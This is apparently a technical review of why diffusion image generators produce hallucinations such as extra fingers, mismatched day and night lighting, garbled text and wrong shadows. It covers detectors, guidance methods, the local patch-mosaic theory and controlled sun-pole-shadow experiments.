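The hand figures come from about 130 pictures labelled by eye, 40 of which had the wrong number of fingers. At those rates, roughly a tenth of the hands that passed the filter would still be wrong. The choice of steps also matters, since the last 15 worked for the numbers but the shapes needed a window between steps 850 and 700.

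Aithal and colleagues also used the detector to clean training data. When they repeatedly trained new models on the output of old ones, the share of pictures with duplicate shapes started at about 5% and grew at a rapidly increasing rate. In the grid experiment, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one after 20 generations. Filtering each generation's output slowed the decline.

Later tests of the detector gave conflicting results. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) discarded the 10% of samples that the detector rated worst. This cut hallucinations by 11.6% on one shapes dataset, 17.6% on another and 9.2% on hands. Discarding samples at random would have cut them by about 10%. They generated hands in only 25 steps, which gave the detector fewer guesses to compare. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations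 in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) found that the detector separated good hands from bad ones well, but they had tuned its range of steps for the best result.

### Sharpening the score

If smoothing causes the errors, sharpening the score should prevent them. Chandran and colleagues sharpen it during generation by subtracting a small multiple of its second derivative, which is largest in the gaps between modes. This reduced the number of stray samples per 100,000 from 250 to 28 on the line and from 1,627 to 365 on the grid. With the simple shapes, the share of pictures with duplicate shapes fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank pictures rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, so the share of good pictures stayed at 92%.

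Triaridis and colleagues argue that sharpening everywhere is a mistake because some interpolation is useful. A hand with a skin tone between two in the training data is a perfectly good hand, whereas one halfway between two finger positions may have six fingers. Their method, Dynamic Guidance, sharpens the score only between chosen classes. At each step, a classifier looks at the noisy sample $x_t$, picks the class $c^*$ that it most resembles, and pushes the sample further that way:

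$$\hat s = s_\theta(x_t,t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(c^* \mid x_t)$$

λ sets the strength of the push. Ordinary classifier guidance fixes the class at the start, but Dynamic Guidance lets the class change as the picture develops. It reduced hallucinations by 74% on pictures that should contain only one type of shape, 73% on pictures that should not repeat a shape, and 45% on pictures of hands.

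Triaridis and colleagues also adapted the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model. A prompt such as "a horse in a field" leaves the pose open, and they suggest that the model may shift between poses and draw a horse with extra legs. In the adapted method, a language model first writes more specific prompts, such as one for a galloping horse and one for a horse lying down. A vision-language model then examines the partly generated picture and switches to the prompt that fits it best. Eighteen people judged the results, and the share of pictures they considered hallucinated fell from 52.7% to 45.3%, a modest drop compared with those for shapes and hands.

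Bhosale and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, Variance-Guided Score Modulation, penalizes the model when the score varies too slowly from place to place, most heavily in the last, least noisy steps. In their main comparison, it cut the share of malformed hands from 23.3% to 5.2% and of faulty shape pictures from 29.5% to 3.0%. They also built a dataset of chessboards, where software can check whether a position is legal. With the same kind of model, the share of illegal boards fell only from 71% to 56%. Either the penalty does not sharpen the score enough for chess, or smoothing is only part of the problem.

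They also criticise Dynamic Guidance for causing mode collapse, in which a model stops producing some kinds of picture. Recall measures how much of the variety in real data a model covers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they cite a recall of 0.23 for Dynamic Guidance and 0.51 for their own method. But the model that Triaridis and colleagues used to test Dynamic Guidance scored only 0.26 without any guidance, so most of the gap probably comes from the starting model. Triaridis and colleagues do acknowledge that Dynamic Guidance over-represents some classes.

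### More steps, more wrong hands

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call mode interpolation a qualitative hypothesis and set out to measure errors more systematically. Their CountHalluSet has three parts, each with a strict rule about how many of each thing can appear. ToyShape contains 30,000 pictures with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. SimObject contains 30,000 computer renderings of a table with at most one mug, one apple and one clock. RealHand contains 5,050 photographs of hands with five fingers. They trained a diffusion model on each part and used other networks to count the objects or fingers in the generated pictures.

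Aithal and colleagues' results suggest that extra denoising steps should help. The extra steps helped with the shapes and the objects, but not with the hands. These figures cover the original sampler (the procedure that carries out the denoising steps) and the simpler of two faster ones.

| Sampler and steps | ToyShape, wrong count | SimObject, wrong count | RealHand, wrong count | RealHand, too malformed to count |
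|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 25 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| Fast, 50 | 2.8% | 9.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Fast, 100 | 2.3% | 8.9% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| Original, 1,000 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 2.4% |

Fu and colleagues suggest that extra steps may exaggerate local inconsistencies in complex pictures. The last column supports a simpler explanation for much of the rise. With more steps, fewer hands are too malformed to count, and some of the newly countable ones have the wrong number of fingers. Among countable hands, the error rate barely changes, from 15.8% at 25 steps to 16.3% at 100, whereas the shapes clearly improved. The slow sampler did best throughout, but it also adds fresh noise at every step, so its advantage may not come from the number of steps alone.

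The study also tested the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. A better FID went with fewer counting errors on SimObject but more on RealHand. FID tracked malformed hands much more reliably than it tracked counting errors. A model can therefore improve on a standard quality score while breaking rules more often.

### Extra directions of change

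Sobieski and colleagues present their account as complementary to mode interpolation. It is based on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a picture can change slightly and still be something the model would produce. A hand can vary in skin tone, angle and how far the fingers spread. If the number of fingers can also vary in the model's pictures, they have one more way to change than pictures of real hands do.

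They estimated this dimension by adding a little noise to a finished picture and measuring the network's error in predicting that noise. On 128 generated hands, high values identified the malformed ones better than Aithal and colleagues' detector did. They then developed Intrinsic Quenching, which steers a picture toward lower values during the late steps of generation. Their analysis shows that this also moves pictures toward peaks of probability and away from the gaps between them, so the two accounts overlap.

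For comparison, they ran several rival methods on the same hand model. One was *RODS* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which looks for abrupt changes in the score around the current sample and then takes a more cautious step. Human judges marked the malformed hands without knowing which method had made each picture.

| Method | Malformed hands |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Dynamic Guidance | 29.7% |
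| RODS (better of two versions) | 25.8% |
| Intrinsic Quenching | 9.0% |

Dynamic Guidance made no difference here, although it had removed 45% of hallucinations in its creators' test on images of hands. The two groups used different diffusion models and different samplers, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

The advantage of Intrinsic Quenching shrank on more varied pictures. On animal faces, the share of malformed results fell only from 6.9% to 5.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL, it fell from 77.1% to 53.1% over 64 pictures, all made from a prompt the researchers chose because it often produced bad hands. No single setting worked for every picture. Sobieski and colleagues point out that a normal hand in front of an elaborate pattern can have as high a dimension as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain wall.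 A busy street would presumably cause the same problem.

### Between noon and midnight

These experiments mostly concern shapes, fingers and limbs, so applying them to a mixed day and night scene is a matter of inference. Suppose the two modes are photographs of a street at noon and at midnight. Under the formal definition, an in-between image is

$$\theta x + (1-\theta)\,y$$

where $x$ is the noon picture, $y$ is the midnight picture, and θ is a single number between 0 and 1 that applies to every pixel. With θ at one half, the sky is midway between bright blue and black, and the pavement is midway between sunlit and dark, with faint pools of lamplight. The result looks like a double exposure. A noon sky over a lamplit street would need θ to be 1 in the sky and 0 on the ground, so averaging whole images predicts the wrong picture.

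The distance between day and night pictures also counts against this version. Noon and midnight pictures differ at nearly every pixel, whereas the strays in the grid experiment appeared only between nearest neighbours. Real photographs of twilight also fill the gap between day and night. Even without them, a model might produce a believable dusk. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) describes models that were trained only on faces with a clear smile or no smile, yet could still generate slight smiles.

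Interpolation among learned features is more promising, and it can differ greatly from blending pixels. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) describes an experiment that added noise to two photographs of faces, blended the noisy versions and then removed the noise. With no added noise, the result was a plain mixture of the two photographs, but after 1,000 steps of noise, the results were entirely new faces.

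In the shapes test, the region between a high square and a low square contained pictures with both squares. Features midway between day and night might similarly produce day in one part of the picture and night in another. This is the closest mode interpolation comes to explaining the impossible street, but it doesn't explain why the sky would be light and the pavement dark, or why the result wouldn't be dusk. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because almost any strange picture lies between two normal ones in some set of features. A fair test would have to specify the features in advance.

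The variance detector might miss such a picture because it responds to predictions that keep changing, and a model could predict a bright sky and a dark street early and keep predicting them.

Extra directions of change describe the error more naturally. In real daytime photographs of a street, the sky and pavement brighten and darken together as the sun's height changes. A model that lets their brightness vary separately has added a direction of change that doesn't exist in real streets, much as a model might vary the number of fingers on a hand. This doesn't explain why the model would lose the connection between sky and street. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks can generate the parts of an image almost independently of one another, which may be the reason.

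## Theory: pictures assembled from locally consistent patches

Kamb and Ganguli offer a theory of how a generated image can show a noon sky over a lamplit street even though every small part of it looks right. Blending whole pictures can't produce such a scene, because the sky has to come from one kind of picture and the street from another.

A network that learned the perfect score function could only copy its training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli therefore looked for the limits that prevent a convolutional network from learning that function. They worked out the best score function it could learn under those limits and compared the resulting pictures with those made by trained networks.

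### Three versions of the score

Let $D$ be the training set, $y$ one of its pictures and $x_t$ the noisy image at step $t$. As before, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The perfect or "ideal" score is

$$s(x_t) = \sum_{y\in D} W(y\mid x_t)\,\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y - x_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

The fraction is an arrow from the noisy image toward the training picture $y$. The factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is there because the noising process fades a picture as it adds noise. The weight $W$ is the probability that the noisy image started out as $y$:

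$$W(y\mid x_t) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_{y'\in D}\exp\left(-\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y'\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}$$

The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of squared differences over all pixels. The sum in the denominator runs over every training picture $y'$ and makes the weights add up to 1. The whole image shares one set of weights, so every pixel moves toward the same training picture.

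The first limit is locality, the property that each part of an image is computed only from its neighbourhood. Let $\Omega_p$ be a square patch of pixels centred on pixel $p$. The best local score at that pixel is

$$s(x_t)_p = \sum_{y\in D} W(y_{\Omega_p}\mid x_{t,\Omega_p})\,\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_p - x_{t,p}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

The subscripts $p$ and $\Omega_p$ mean the value at that pixel and the values in the patch around it. $W$ has the same form as before but compares only the patches. Each pixel therefore has its own weights, so a pixel in the sky can move toward a noon photograph while a pixel on the pavement moves toward a midnight one.

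The second limit is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Convolutional layers have this property because their filters have no information about where in the picture they are. The equivariant local score therefore sums over patches from every position in every training picture. Most networks pad the edges of an image with zeros, which reveals the position of pixels near the edge, so Kamb and Ganguli adjust the formula to match edge pixels only with edge patches.

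The three resulting generators are called the ideal score machine, the local score machine and the equivariant local score machine. None needs training, because the formulas use the training pictures directly.

Kamb and Ganguli also prove that if the process settles down, the two local machines produce an image in which every pixel has exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch closest to that pixel's surroundings. They call this image a patch mosaic.

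Their simplest example uses two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Each pixel in the finished image must match the majority of the nine pixels in the patch centred on it. A single white pixel in a black area fails. Pixels along a straight border between a black half and a white half pass, because each matches six of the nine. An image split cleanly in two, much like a bright sky above a dark street, therefore has no local fault.

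### A street with two training pictures

We can turn that example into a day and night scene small enough to calculate. Suppose the training set contains two pictures of the same street, one by day and one by night. Each picture has two regions that are far apart, the sky and the street, with 100 pixels each. Every pixel is +1 in the day picture and −1 in the night picture.

Under the ideal score, the sum of all 200 noisy values determines the result. If it is positive, the day picture has the larger weight and both regions become day. Now suppose each patch covers only one region. The sky and the street then each depend only on their own noise. The starting noise in the two regions is unrelated, so all four combinations of day and night are equally likely.

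| Sky | Street | Ideal score | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 50% | 25% |
| Night | Night | 50% | 25% |
| Day | Night | 0% | 25% |
| Night | Day | 0% | 25% |

Half the results under the local score are mixed. The third row is the impossible street, and the last is its reverse.

A shared choice early in the process removes nearly all of these. Suppose the patches cover the whole frame at first and shrink to a single region later. While they cover the frame, both regions move toward the same training picture. A mixed result can occur only if the remaining noise happens to leave one region on the wrong side at the moment the patches shrink. The chance of a mixed result is then

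$$2q(1-q), \qquad q = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{n\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels in each region, $\bar\alpha$ is the noise setting at which the patches shrink, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a number below $z$. With 100 pixels in each region, the results are as follows.

| $\bar\alpha$ when the patches shrink | Noise as a share of total variance | Mixed results |
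|---|---|---|
| 0 (never shared) | 100% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 27% |
| 0.04 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.09% |

The regions need to share information only while the image is still mostly noise. Overall brightness emerges early because it is an average over many pixels, which cancels most of the noise. In a larger picture, with thousands of pixels in the sky, it would emerge even earlier.

### Tests on small images

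Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on individual pictures. They gave their formulas and a trained network the same starting noise, then compared the two finished images pixel by pixel. They measured the match by r², the share of the variation in one image that the other accounts for, and took the median over 100 images. They used two convolutional designs without attention. The ResNet could use at most 17 × 17 pixels of a 32 × 32 image at each step, while the UNet could in principle use all of it.

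For each case, the table shows the score of the better of the two local machines and, for comparison, that of the ideal machine, which can only copy.

| Training pictures | ResNet, local theory | ResNet, copying | UNet, local theory | UNet, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
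| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Copying gets a score well above zero because pictures in the same collection resemble one another, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the local score alone. This gap is widest on CIFAR10, where the pictures vary a lot.

The equivariant machine did best or tied in every case except the UNet trained on faces, where the local machine scored 0.90 and the equivariant one 0.85. Eyes and mouths appear in much the same place in every CelebA picture, and the UNet apparently learned to use position. Street photographs are similarly regular, since the sky is nearly always at the top. But a mixed day and night scene can be assembled without moving any patches, because the sky can come from the top of one photograph and the pavement from the bottom of another.

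The theory does not predict the size of the patches. Kamb and Ganguli estimated it at each step by finding the size that best matched the trained networks. The best size was large at the noisy start and shrank to 3 × 3 pixels by the end.

The pictures were also tiny, and the networks took at most a class label such as "dog", never a written prompt. The later *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) put several patch theories into one framework and replaced hard-edged patches with ones that fade out gradually. This brought the predictions closer to the networks' pictures, but the largest images were still only 64 × 64 pixels, showing faces and animals. None of these tests measured lighting, so applying the theory to a mixed day and night scene is an inference.

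### Novelty and error from the same process

If each of an image's $K$ regions can match any of $N$ training pictures independently of the others, there are $N^K$ possible combinations. Ten regions and 100 pictures already allow $10^{20}$. Kamb and Ganguli see this as the source of a convolutional model's creativity.

In the day and night example, both new combinations are errors, because the brightness of the sky constrains the brightness of the street. If the two regions were a parked car and a shop sign, the same recombination would produce two plausible new street scenes. The formulas treat both cases alike. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Kamb and Ganguli place creativity and inconsistency on a spectrum and say that one mechanism predicts both.

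Their evidence for the errors comes from networks trained on FashionMNIST, which sometimes generated trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. The equivariant local machine produced the same faults from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli trace them to the late steps, when the patches are less than about five pixels wide. A patch that small can show the edge of a trouser leg but not how many legs the garment already has.

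Unlike a third leg, the overall brightness of a sky or street emerges at the noisy start of generation, when the patches are largest. The theory therefore suggests that a model should get limbs wrong more easily than the time of day, provided its early patches are large enough to reach from the sky to the street. The ResNet's patches were never large enough to do this in a single step, though information can still spread that far over several steps.

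Late steps might add smaller lighting errors more easily. Cameras use long exposures at night, so a few pixels of lamplit pavement can look much like pavement in daylight. A network working at that scale might therefore put a pool of lamplight on a street that is otherwise in daylight. Nobody has tested this either.

### Attention and transformers

Attention breaks the theory's assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli still compared the equivariant local machine with a UNet that had attention layers and was trained on CIFAR10. The median r² was 0.77, well below the scores without attention but well above the 0.48 for copying.

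Attention most often turned the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, but some pictures were as incoherent as the mosaic, and others were coherent but looked little like it. The conference slides show a generated dog with three eyes in the places where the local machine had put similar features.

*Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the formulas to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. The attention layer adds a context term, which gives most weight to patches with similar features elsewhere in the image.

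Finn and colleagues tested the idea on pictures containing four pairs of coloured patches. Within a picture, the first colour in a pair determined the second, so if one red patch went with blue, every red patch had to. The pairings changed from picture to picture, so a network could not follow the rule by learning fixed pairs. They report that small networks with attention followed the rule more consistently than a purely convolutional one. Matching a street to its sky is a similar task, although the colour rule is exact and the patches are much simpler than photographs. They describe the work as preliminary.

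Many newer generators are diffusion transformers, which rely on attention throughout. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when such models need information from across the frame. They tested two trained models: DiT-XL, which accepts class labels, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which accepts written prompts. They measured how much the score changed when they restricted attention so that each piece of the image could draw only on nearby pieces and, separately, when they removed the label or prompt.

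The two changes were largest at about the same stage, which in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was very close to the noisy start. This fits the two-picture example, where a shared choice at the start was enough to make the sky and street match. A mismatch at that stage might well persist, as the night sky did in the picture of the wolf and the bat.

The timing was less clear for DiT-XL. On a scale where 0 is a clean image and 1 is pure noise, the score changed most at about 0.2. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues added noise to finished images and removed it again without the label, and the images started turning into other kinds of object at a noise level of about 0.5. The researchers suggest that the model uses the label and information from the whole image later than it should. Their restricted models were not strictly local, because information could still pass from neighbour to neighbour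 through successive layers.

A transformer can use the whole frame, but it may not always do so. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found that transformers generalised better when their attention was more local. Restricting some attention layers to small windows even improved the pictures when training data were scarce. Designers therefore have a reason to encourage local attention, even though it can let the lighting of the sky and the street become inconsistent.

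### Prompts that govern part of the picture

A written prompt can also help distant regions share information, since the whole image can draw on the word "night". *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extended the idea of a local score to prompts and other conditions. In a local conditional score, each pixel's score depends on only some of the other pixels and only some of the conditions.

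Bradley trained models on computer renderings of one to three objects, giving them the objects' locations, and then tested them with more objects. One model could place up to seven objects correctly, but another could place only two. In the successful model, each part of the picture depended mainly on the locations given near it. When Bradley redesigned the weaker model to work that way, it could place nine.

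The same structure could cause lighting errors. Objects on a table can usually appear in any combination, but a scene can have only one time of day, and a model could combine a noon sky with a lamplit street as easily as it places a ninth object.

In Stable Diffusion XL, however, Bradley found that individual pixels mostly did not depend only on particular parts of the prompt. Some words, such as Bradley's example "watercolor", should affect every pixel, and "night" is presumably another. Naming one time of day in the prompt should therefore help keep the scene consistent. If the prompt names none, as in "a city street", that consistency must come from the image network.

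### Garbled text and independent regions

Image generators are known for signs in which every letter is well formed but the words are nonsense. Lu and colleagues attribute this to local generation bias, a tendency to generate each region mainly from its own pixels. They measure it with the Local Dependency Ratio:

$$\mathrm{LDR} = \frac{\|\partial s_R/\partial x_R\|^2}{\|\partial s_R/\partial x\|^2}$$

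Here $s_R$ is the score in a region $R$, $x_R$ is the noisy input in that region, and $x$ is the whole noisy input. The ratio, averaged over many noisy images, is the share of the region's sensitivity that comes from its own pixels. If the ratio is 1, pixels outside the region have no effect on the score inside it.

In one experiment, every training picture contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. Four random digits would obey this rule 6.7% of the time. A UNet with attention obeyed it in 20.6% of its pictures, and its ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. A diffusion transformer eventually reached about 90%, and its accuracy rose sharply as its ratio fell. But it had memorised combinations from the training set. Lu and colleagues had withheld 200 valid combinations from training, and fewer than 0.5% of either network's pictures showed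 a valid combination absent from its training set.

Both networks could link distant digits, so the design alone cannot explain the bias. Lu and colleagues show mathematically, for a small two-layer network, that training itself can produce it. When any two symbols are statistically independent, the network first learns each symbol separately and then has trouble learning a rule that involves several symbols. Lu and colleagues also found high ratios when two large models, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, generated images containing text.

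The comparison with lighting is weak because one of the four digits gives almost no information about any other single digit, whereas a bright sky gives a great deal about the street. The mathematical result does not cover regions that are so strongly related. Lu and colleagues did see the same bias early in training with real English words and Chinese characters, whose parts are not fully independent, but these are still a poor match for a sky and the ground it lights.

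Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from correlations between pixels in the training pictures, not from the convolutional design. The best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutional layers, showed similar local patterns, and these changed drastically on specialised collections of pictures. If they are right, a model trained on many outdoor photographs should learn to connect the sky with the pavement, because the two brighten and darken together. Some recent models do vary light correctly across a scene.

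Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, place more emphasis on the network's design. They found that small changes to a UNet led to very different kinds of new picture, many of them highly unrealistic. They conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when its design suits the data. Even when photographs contain strong correlations, a network poorly suited to using them may therefore produce unrealistic pictures.

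Under both accounts, a model is less likely to mix noon and midnight wholesale than to make a subtler mistake. A network can learn that bright skies go with bright streets, as they do in nearly every photograph, without learning how the sun's position determines the exact direction and length of a shadow.

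## Controlled experiments on the rule linking sun and shadow

Han and colleagues tested how precisely diffusion models learn the relation between a light and the shadow it causes. They first looked for errors in pictures from two large text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 Dev, then trained much smaller models on simple drawings in which they controlled every length.

### Errors in the large models

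For the prompt "A desert scene with a majestic palace under a bright sun", the large models produced shadows pointing the wrong way, or a symmetrical copy of the palace where its shadow should have been. When the prompt described a plush lion facing the camera in front of a mirror, the reflection also faced the camera instead of showing the lion's back. A glass bottle half in water showed no refraction. Sunflowers faced away from the sun, but this is a weak example because mature sunflowers stop following the sun and mostly face east.

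Four other generators, including DALL·E 3, also failed on some or all of the prompts. One of them, Infinity, builds a picture from coarse to fine scales instead of removing noise, so the problem may not be specific to diffusion. For these four, Han and colleagues made five pictures per prompt and chose the faulty ones by hand. The examples therefore show that such errors happen but not how often.

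### A sun, a pole and a shadow

Han and colleagues designed four tasks to get numerical results. Each task has a coarse rule, which is a qualitative relation between two features, and a fine rule, which is the exact quantitative form of that relation.

Task A uses pictures of a sun, a vertical pole and the pole's shadow on level ground. Under the coarse rule, the sun and the shadow must lie on opposite sides of the pole. Under the fine rule, a straight line must run from the centre of the sun through the top of the pole to the end of the shadow, which means that

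$$l_1 h_2 = l_2 h_1$$

Here $l_1$ is the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, $h_1$ is the height of the sun above the top of the pole, $h_2$ is the height of the pole, and $l_2$ is the length of the shadow. The rule follows from similar triangles, because a ray of sunlight drops by $h_1$ over the horizontal distance $l_1$ to the top of the pole, then continues at the same slope and drops by $h_2$ over the distance $l_2$ to the ground.

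Suppose the sun is 8 units to the side of a 2-unit pole and 4 units above its top. The shadow must then be 8 × 2 ÷ 4 = 4 units long. A 6-unit shadow on the side away from the sun follows the coarse rule but breaks the fine one. This sun is as close as a lamp, but that makes no difference with only one pole in the picture.

The training pictures never included a case like this one, because the recipe in the paper's appendix always puts the sun at twice the height of the pole. This makes $h_1$ equal to $h_2$ and reduces the fine rule to $l_1 = l_2$, so the length of the shadow depends only on how far the sun is to the side. Task A therefore tested whether a model could make two lengths match, not whether it could learn how the sun's height changes a shadow.

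The other three tasks use plain shapes to represent different relations.

| Task | Picture | Coarse rule | Fine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | $l_1 h_2 = l_2 h_1$ |
| B | Two rectangles, for an object and its reflection | The nearer one is longer | Distance from the viewer determines the exact lengths |
| C | Two touching circles | The radii differ | One radius is √2 times the other |
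| D | One square above another | The upper one is smaller | The lower one is 1.5 times as wide |

### Training and results

Han and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model for each task, using 4,000 pictures for Task A and 2,000 for each of the others. The pictures were 32 × 32 pixels. Each model was a UNet with attention layers and took no prompt.

Each trained model then generated 2,000 pictures. A program enlarged them to 128 × 128 pixels, found each object by its colour, and marked a picture as invalid if an object was missing. In the remaining pictures, it located points such as the centre of the sun and the end of the shadow and calculated the lengths. The program found that the training pictures matched the fine rules almost perfectly, so measurement error explains little of the results that follow.

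| Task | Invalid pictures | Coarse-rule violations | r² for the fine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 |
| B | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 |
| C | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 |
| D | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 |

In Task A, only one of about 1,400 valid pictures showed the sun and the shadow on the same side. Han and colleagues explain that to break a coarse rule, the model would have had to generate a kind of picture that never appeared in training.

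The coarse results are less impressive than they look. The coarse rule in Task C is nearly impossible to break, because two circles almost never come out exactly equal. The program also excluded any picture with a missing object, so a sunlit pole with no shadow, which is a serious lighting error, counted as invalid rather than as a violation.

For the fine rule in Task A, Han and colleagues plotted $l_1 h_2$ against $l_2 h_1$ for each picture, left out the most extreme 5%, and fitted a straight line. A model that made every shadow half as long as it should be would still score an r² of 1, because every picture would lie on the fitted line, even though the line would have the wrong slope. They therefore calculated a second figure, which adds the errors in the line's slope and intercept to a measure of spread. Task D had the worst result on this figure, 0.46, despite an r² of 0.79, which suggests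 that its squares had a fairly steady ratio other than 1.5.

Only ten of the Task A pictures came within 1% of the fine rule. The test is very strict, because the longest shadows should be about 64 pixels even in the enlarged pictures, and 1% of that is less than a pixel. Most people would presumably accept many of the pictures that failed. None of the ten that passed was a copy of a training picture, so the model could occasionally produce a correct new scene.

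The Fréchet Inception Distance can also fail to detect such errors, because it compares only the averages and covariances of image features. Han and colleagues constructed two distributions in which two features are related differently, but the distance between the distributions is exactly zero.

### Larger models and more data

Longer training helped only at first. In Task A, r² rose from 0.19 after 200 passes through the training pictures to 0.85 after 400, then stayed at about that level up to 4,000 passes. Almost nothing changed when the training set was increased to 20,000 and then 40,000 pictures, or when the resolution was doubled to 64 × 64.

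Han and colleagues also replaced the UNet, which had 14 million parameters, with transformers of 33 million and 130 million. The transformers still followed the coarse rule but followed the fine rule no better than the UNet did, and one of the smaller ones did slightly worse. All the models used the same training settings, which may not have suited the transformers. Even the largest had only about one-sixtieth as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8 billion.

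One explanation for the difference between the two kinds of rule is geometric. If each picture is treated as a point whose coordinates are the lengths in it, the coarse rule allows two broad regions, one with the sun on the left and one with it on the right. The fine rule allows only a thin sheet within each region, so a small error in any length moves the picture off the sheet. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found a similar pattern in simple two-dimensional data, where diffusion models located the centres of dense regions well but had trouble with narrow or curved shapes.

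### A theorem about isolated patches

Han and colleagues also prove that a certain kind of network can never learn a fine rule exactly. They consider pictures made of patches, in which the first two are

$$x^{(1)} = \zeta u, \qquad x^{(2)} = (1-\zeta)\,v$$

The patterns $u$ and $v$ are fixed and have equal strength, while the random number $\zeta$ changes from picture to picture. The strengths of the two patches always add up to 1, so if the first is strong, the second must be weak. With the perfect score function, the best estimates of the two strengths from a noisy picture also add up to exactly 1.

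The network in the theorem processes each patch separately. Let $a$ be its estimate of the first strength and $b$ its estimate of the second. The noise in the two patches is independent, so for any given value of $\zeta$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(a+b \mid \zeta) = \mathrm{Var}(a \mid \zeta) + \mathrm{Var}(b \mid \zeta)$$

The right-hand side is zero only if both estimates don't depend on the noise in their patches, but a network that has learned anything from a noisy patch will respond to some of that noise. The sum $a+b$ therefore varies when it should always be 1. This argument is simplified. The full theorem assumes a two-layer network with a polynomial activation function, trained until its weights stop changing, with many more pixels in each patch than neurons processing it. In the simplest case, with one linear neuron per patch, the sum is also wrong on average. More training can't remove either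 error.

In the theorem, the error arises because no information passes between the patches, an extreme form of the locality that Kamb and Ganguli studied. With no limits on the network, the same training objective leads to the perfect score function, which obeys the rule. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the claim, made in a plain-language summary by Han and colleagues, that the root cause is a mismatch between the training objective and the rules in the data.

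The theorem does not apply to the UNet in Task A or to large text-to-image models that use attention, because attention passes information between patches. The UNet stopped improving at an r² of 0.85, and the reason is still unknown.

### Steering toward the fine rule

Since the models sometimes got the fine rule right, Han and colleagues tried to make this happen more often. They trained a classifier to distinguish pictures that satisfied the fine rule from those that satisfied only the coarse one, and used it in two ways. In guidance, the classifier steers the picture toward the fine rule as the diffusion model removes noise. In filtering, a classifier trained on clean pictures discards finished pictures that appear to break the rule. The table shows the combined error figure, where lower is better.

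| Task | No remedy | Guidance | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Both methods helped, but neither came close to removing the error. In Task A, each raised r² from 0.85 to 0.90. The classifier was the weak point. It chose among three equally common classes, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. The version used for guidance was right only 51 to 63% of the time, and versions trained on clean pictures reached 60 to 80%. A shadow that is slightly too long changes only a few pixels, and noise easily hides them.

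The remedy also requires someone to know the rule in advance and make examples that break it, which is much harder for photographs than for poles and squares. *Embedding Physical Reasoning into Diffusion-Based Shadow Generation Under the Sun and Sky* (2025) instead gives a shadow generator estimates of the light's direction and the scene's shape. Another option is to generate the parts of a picture in sequence, so that later parts can depend on earlier ones. *Spatial Reasoning with Denoising Models* (2025) reports that this greatly reduced errors in Sudoku puzzles made of handwritten digits, which standard diffusion models failed to solve.

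### Rules that models do learn exactly

Later experiments show that diffusion models can follow some exact rules. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained transformers on 6 × 6 grids of black and white cells. In one set of experiments, each grid was divided into groups, and every group had to contain an even number of cells of one colour. The models learned this rule almost perfectly for groups of up to four cells, but each extra cell made learning take about ten times as long, and the models never learned the rule for groups of nine or more.

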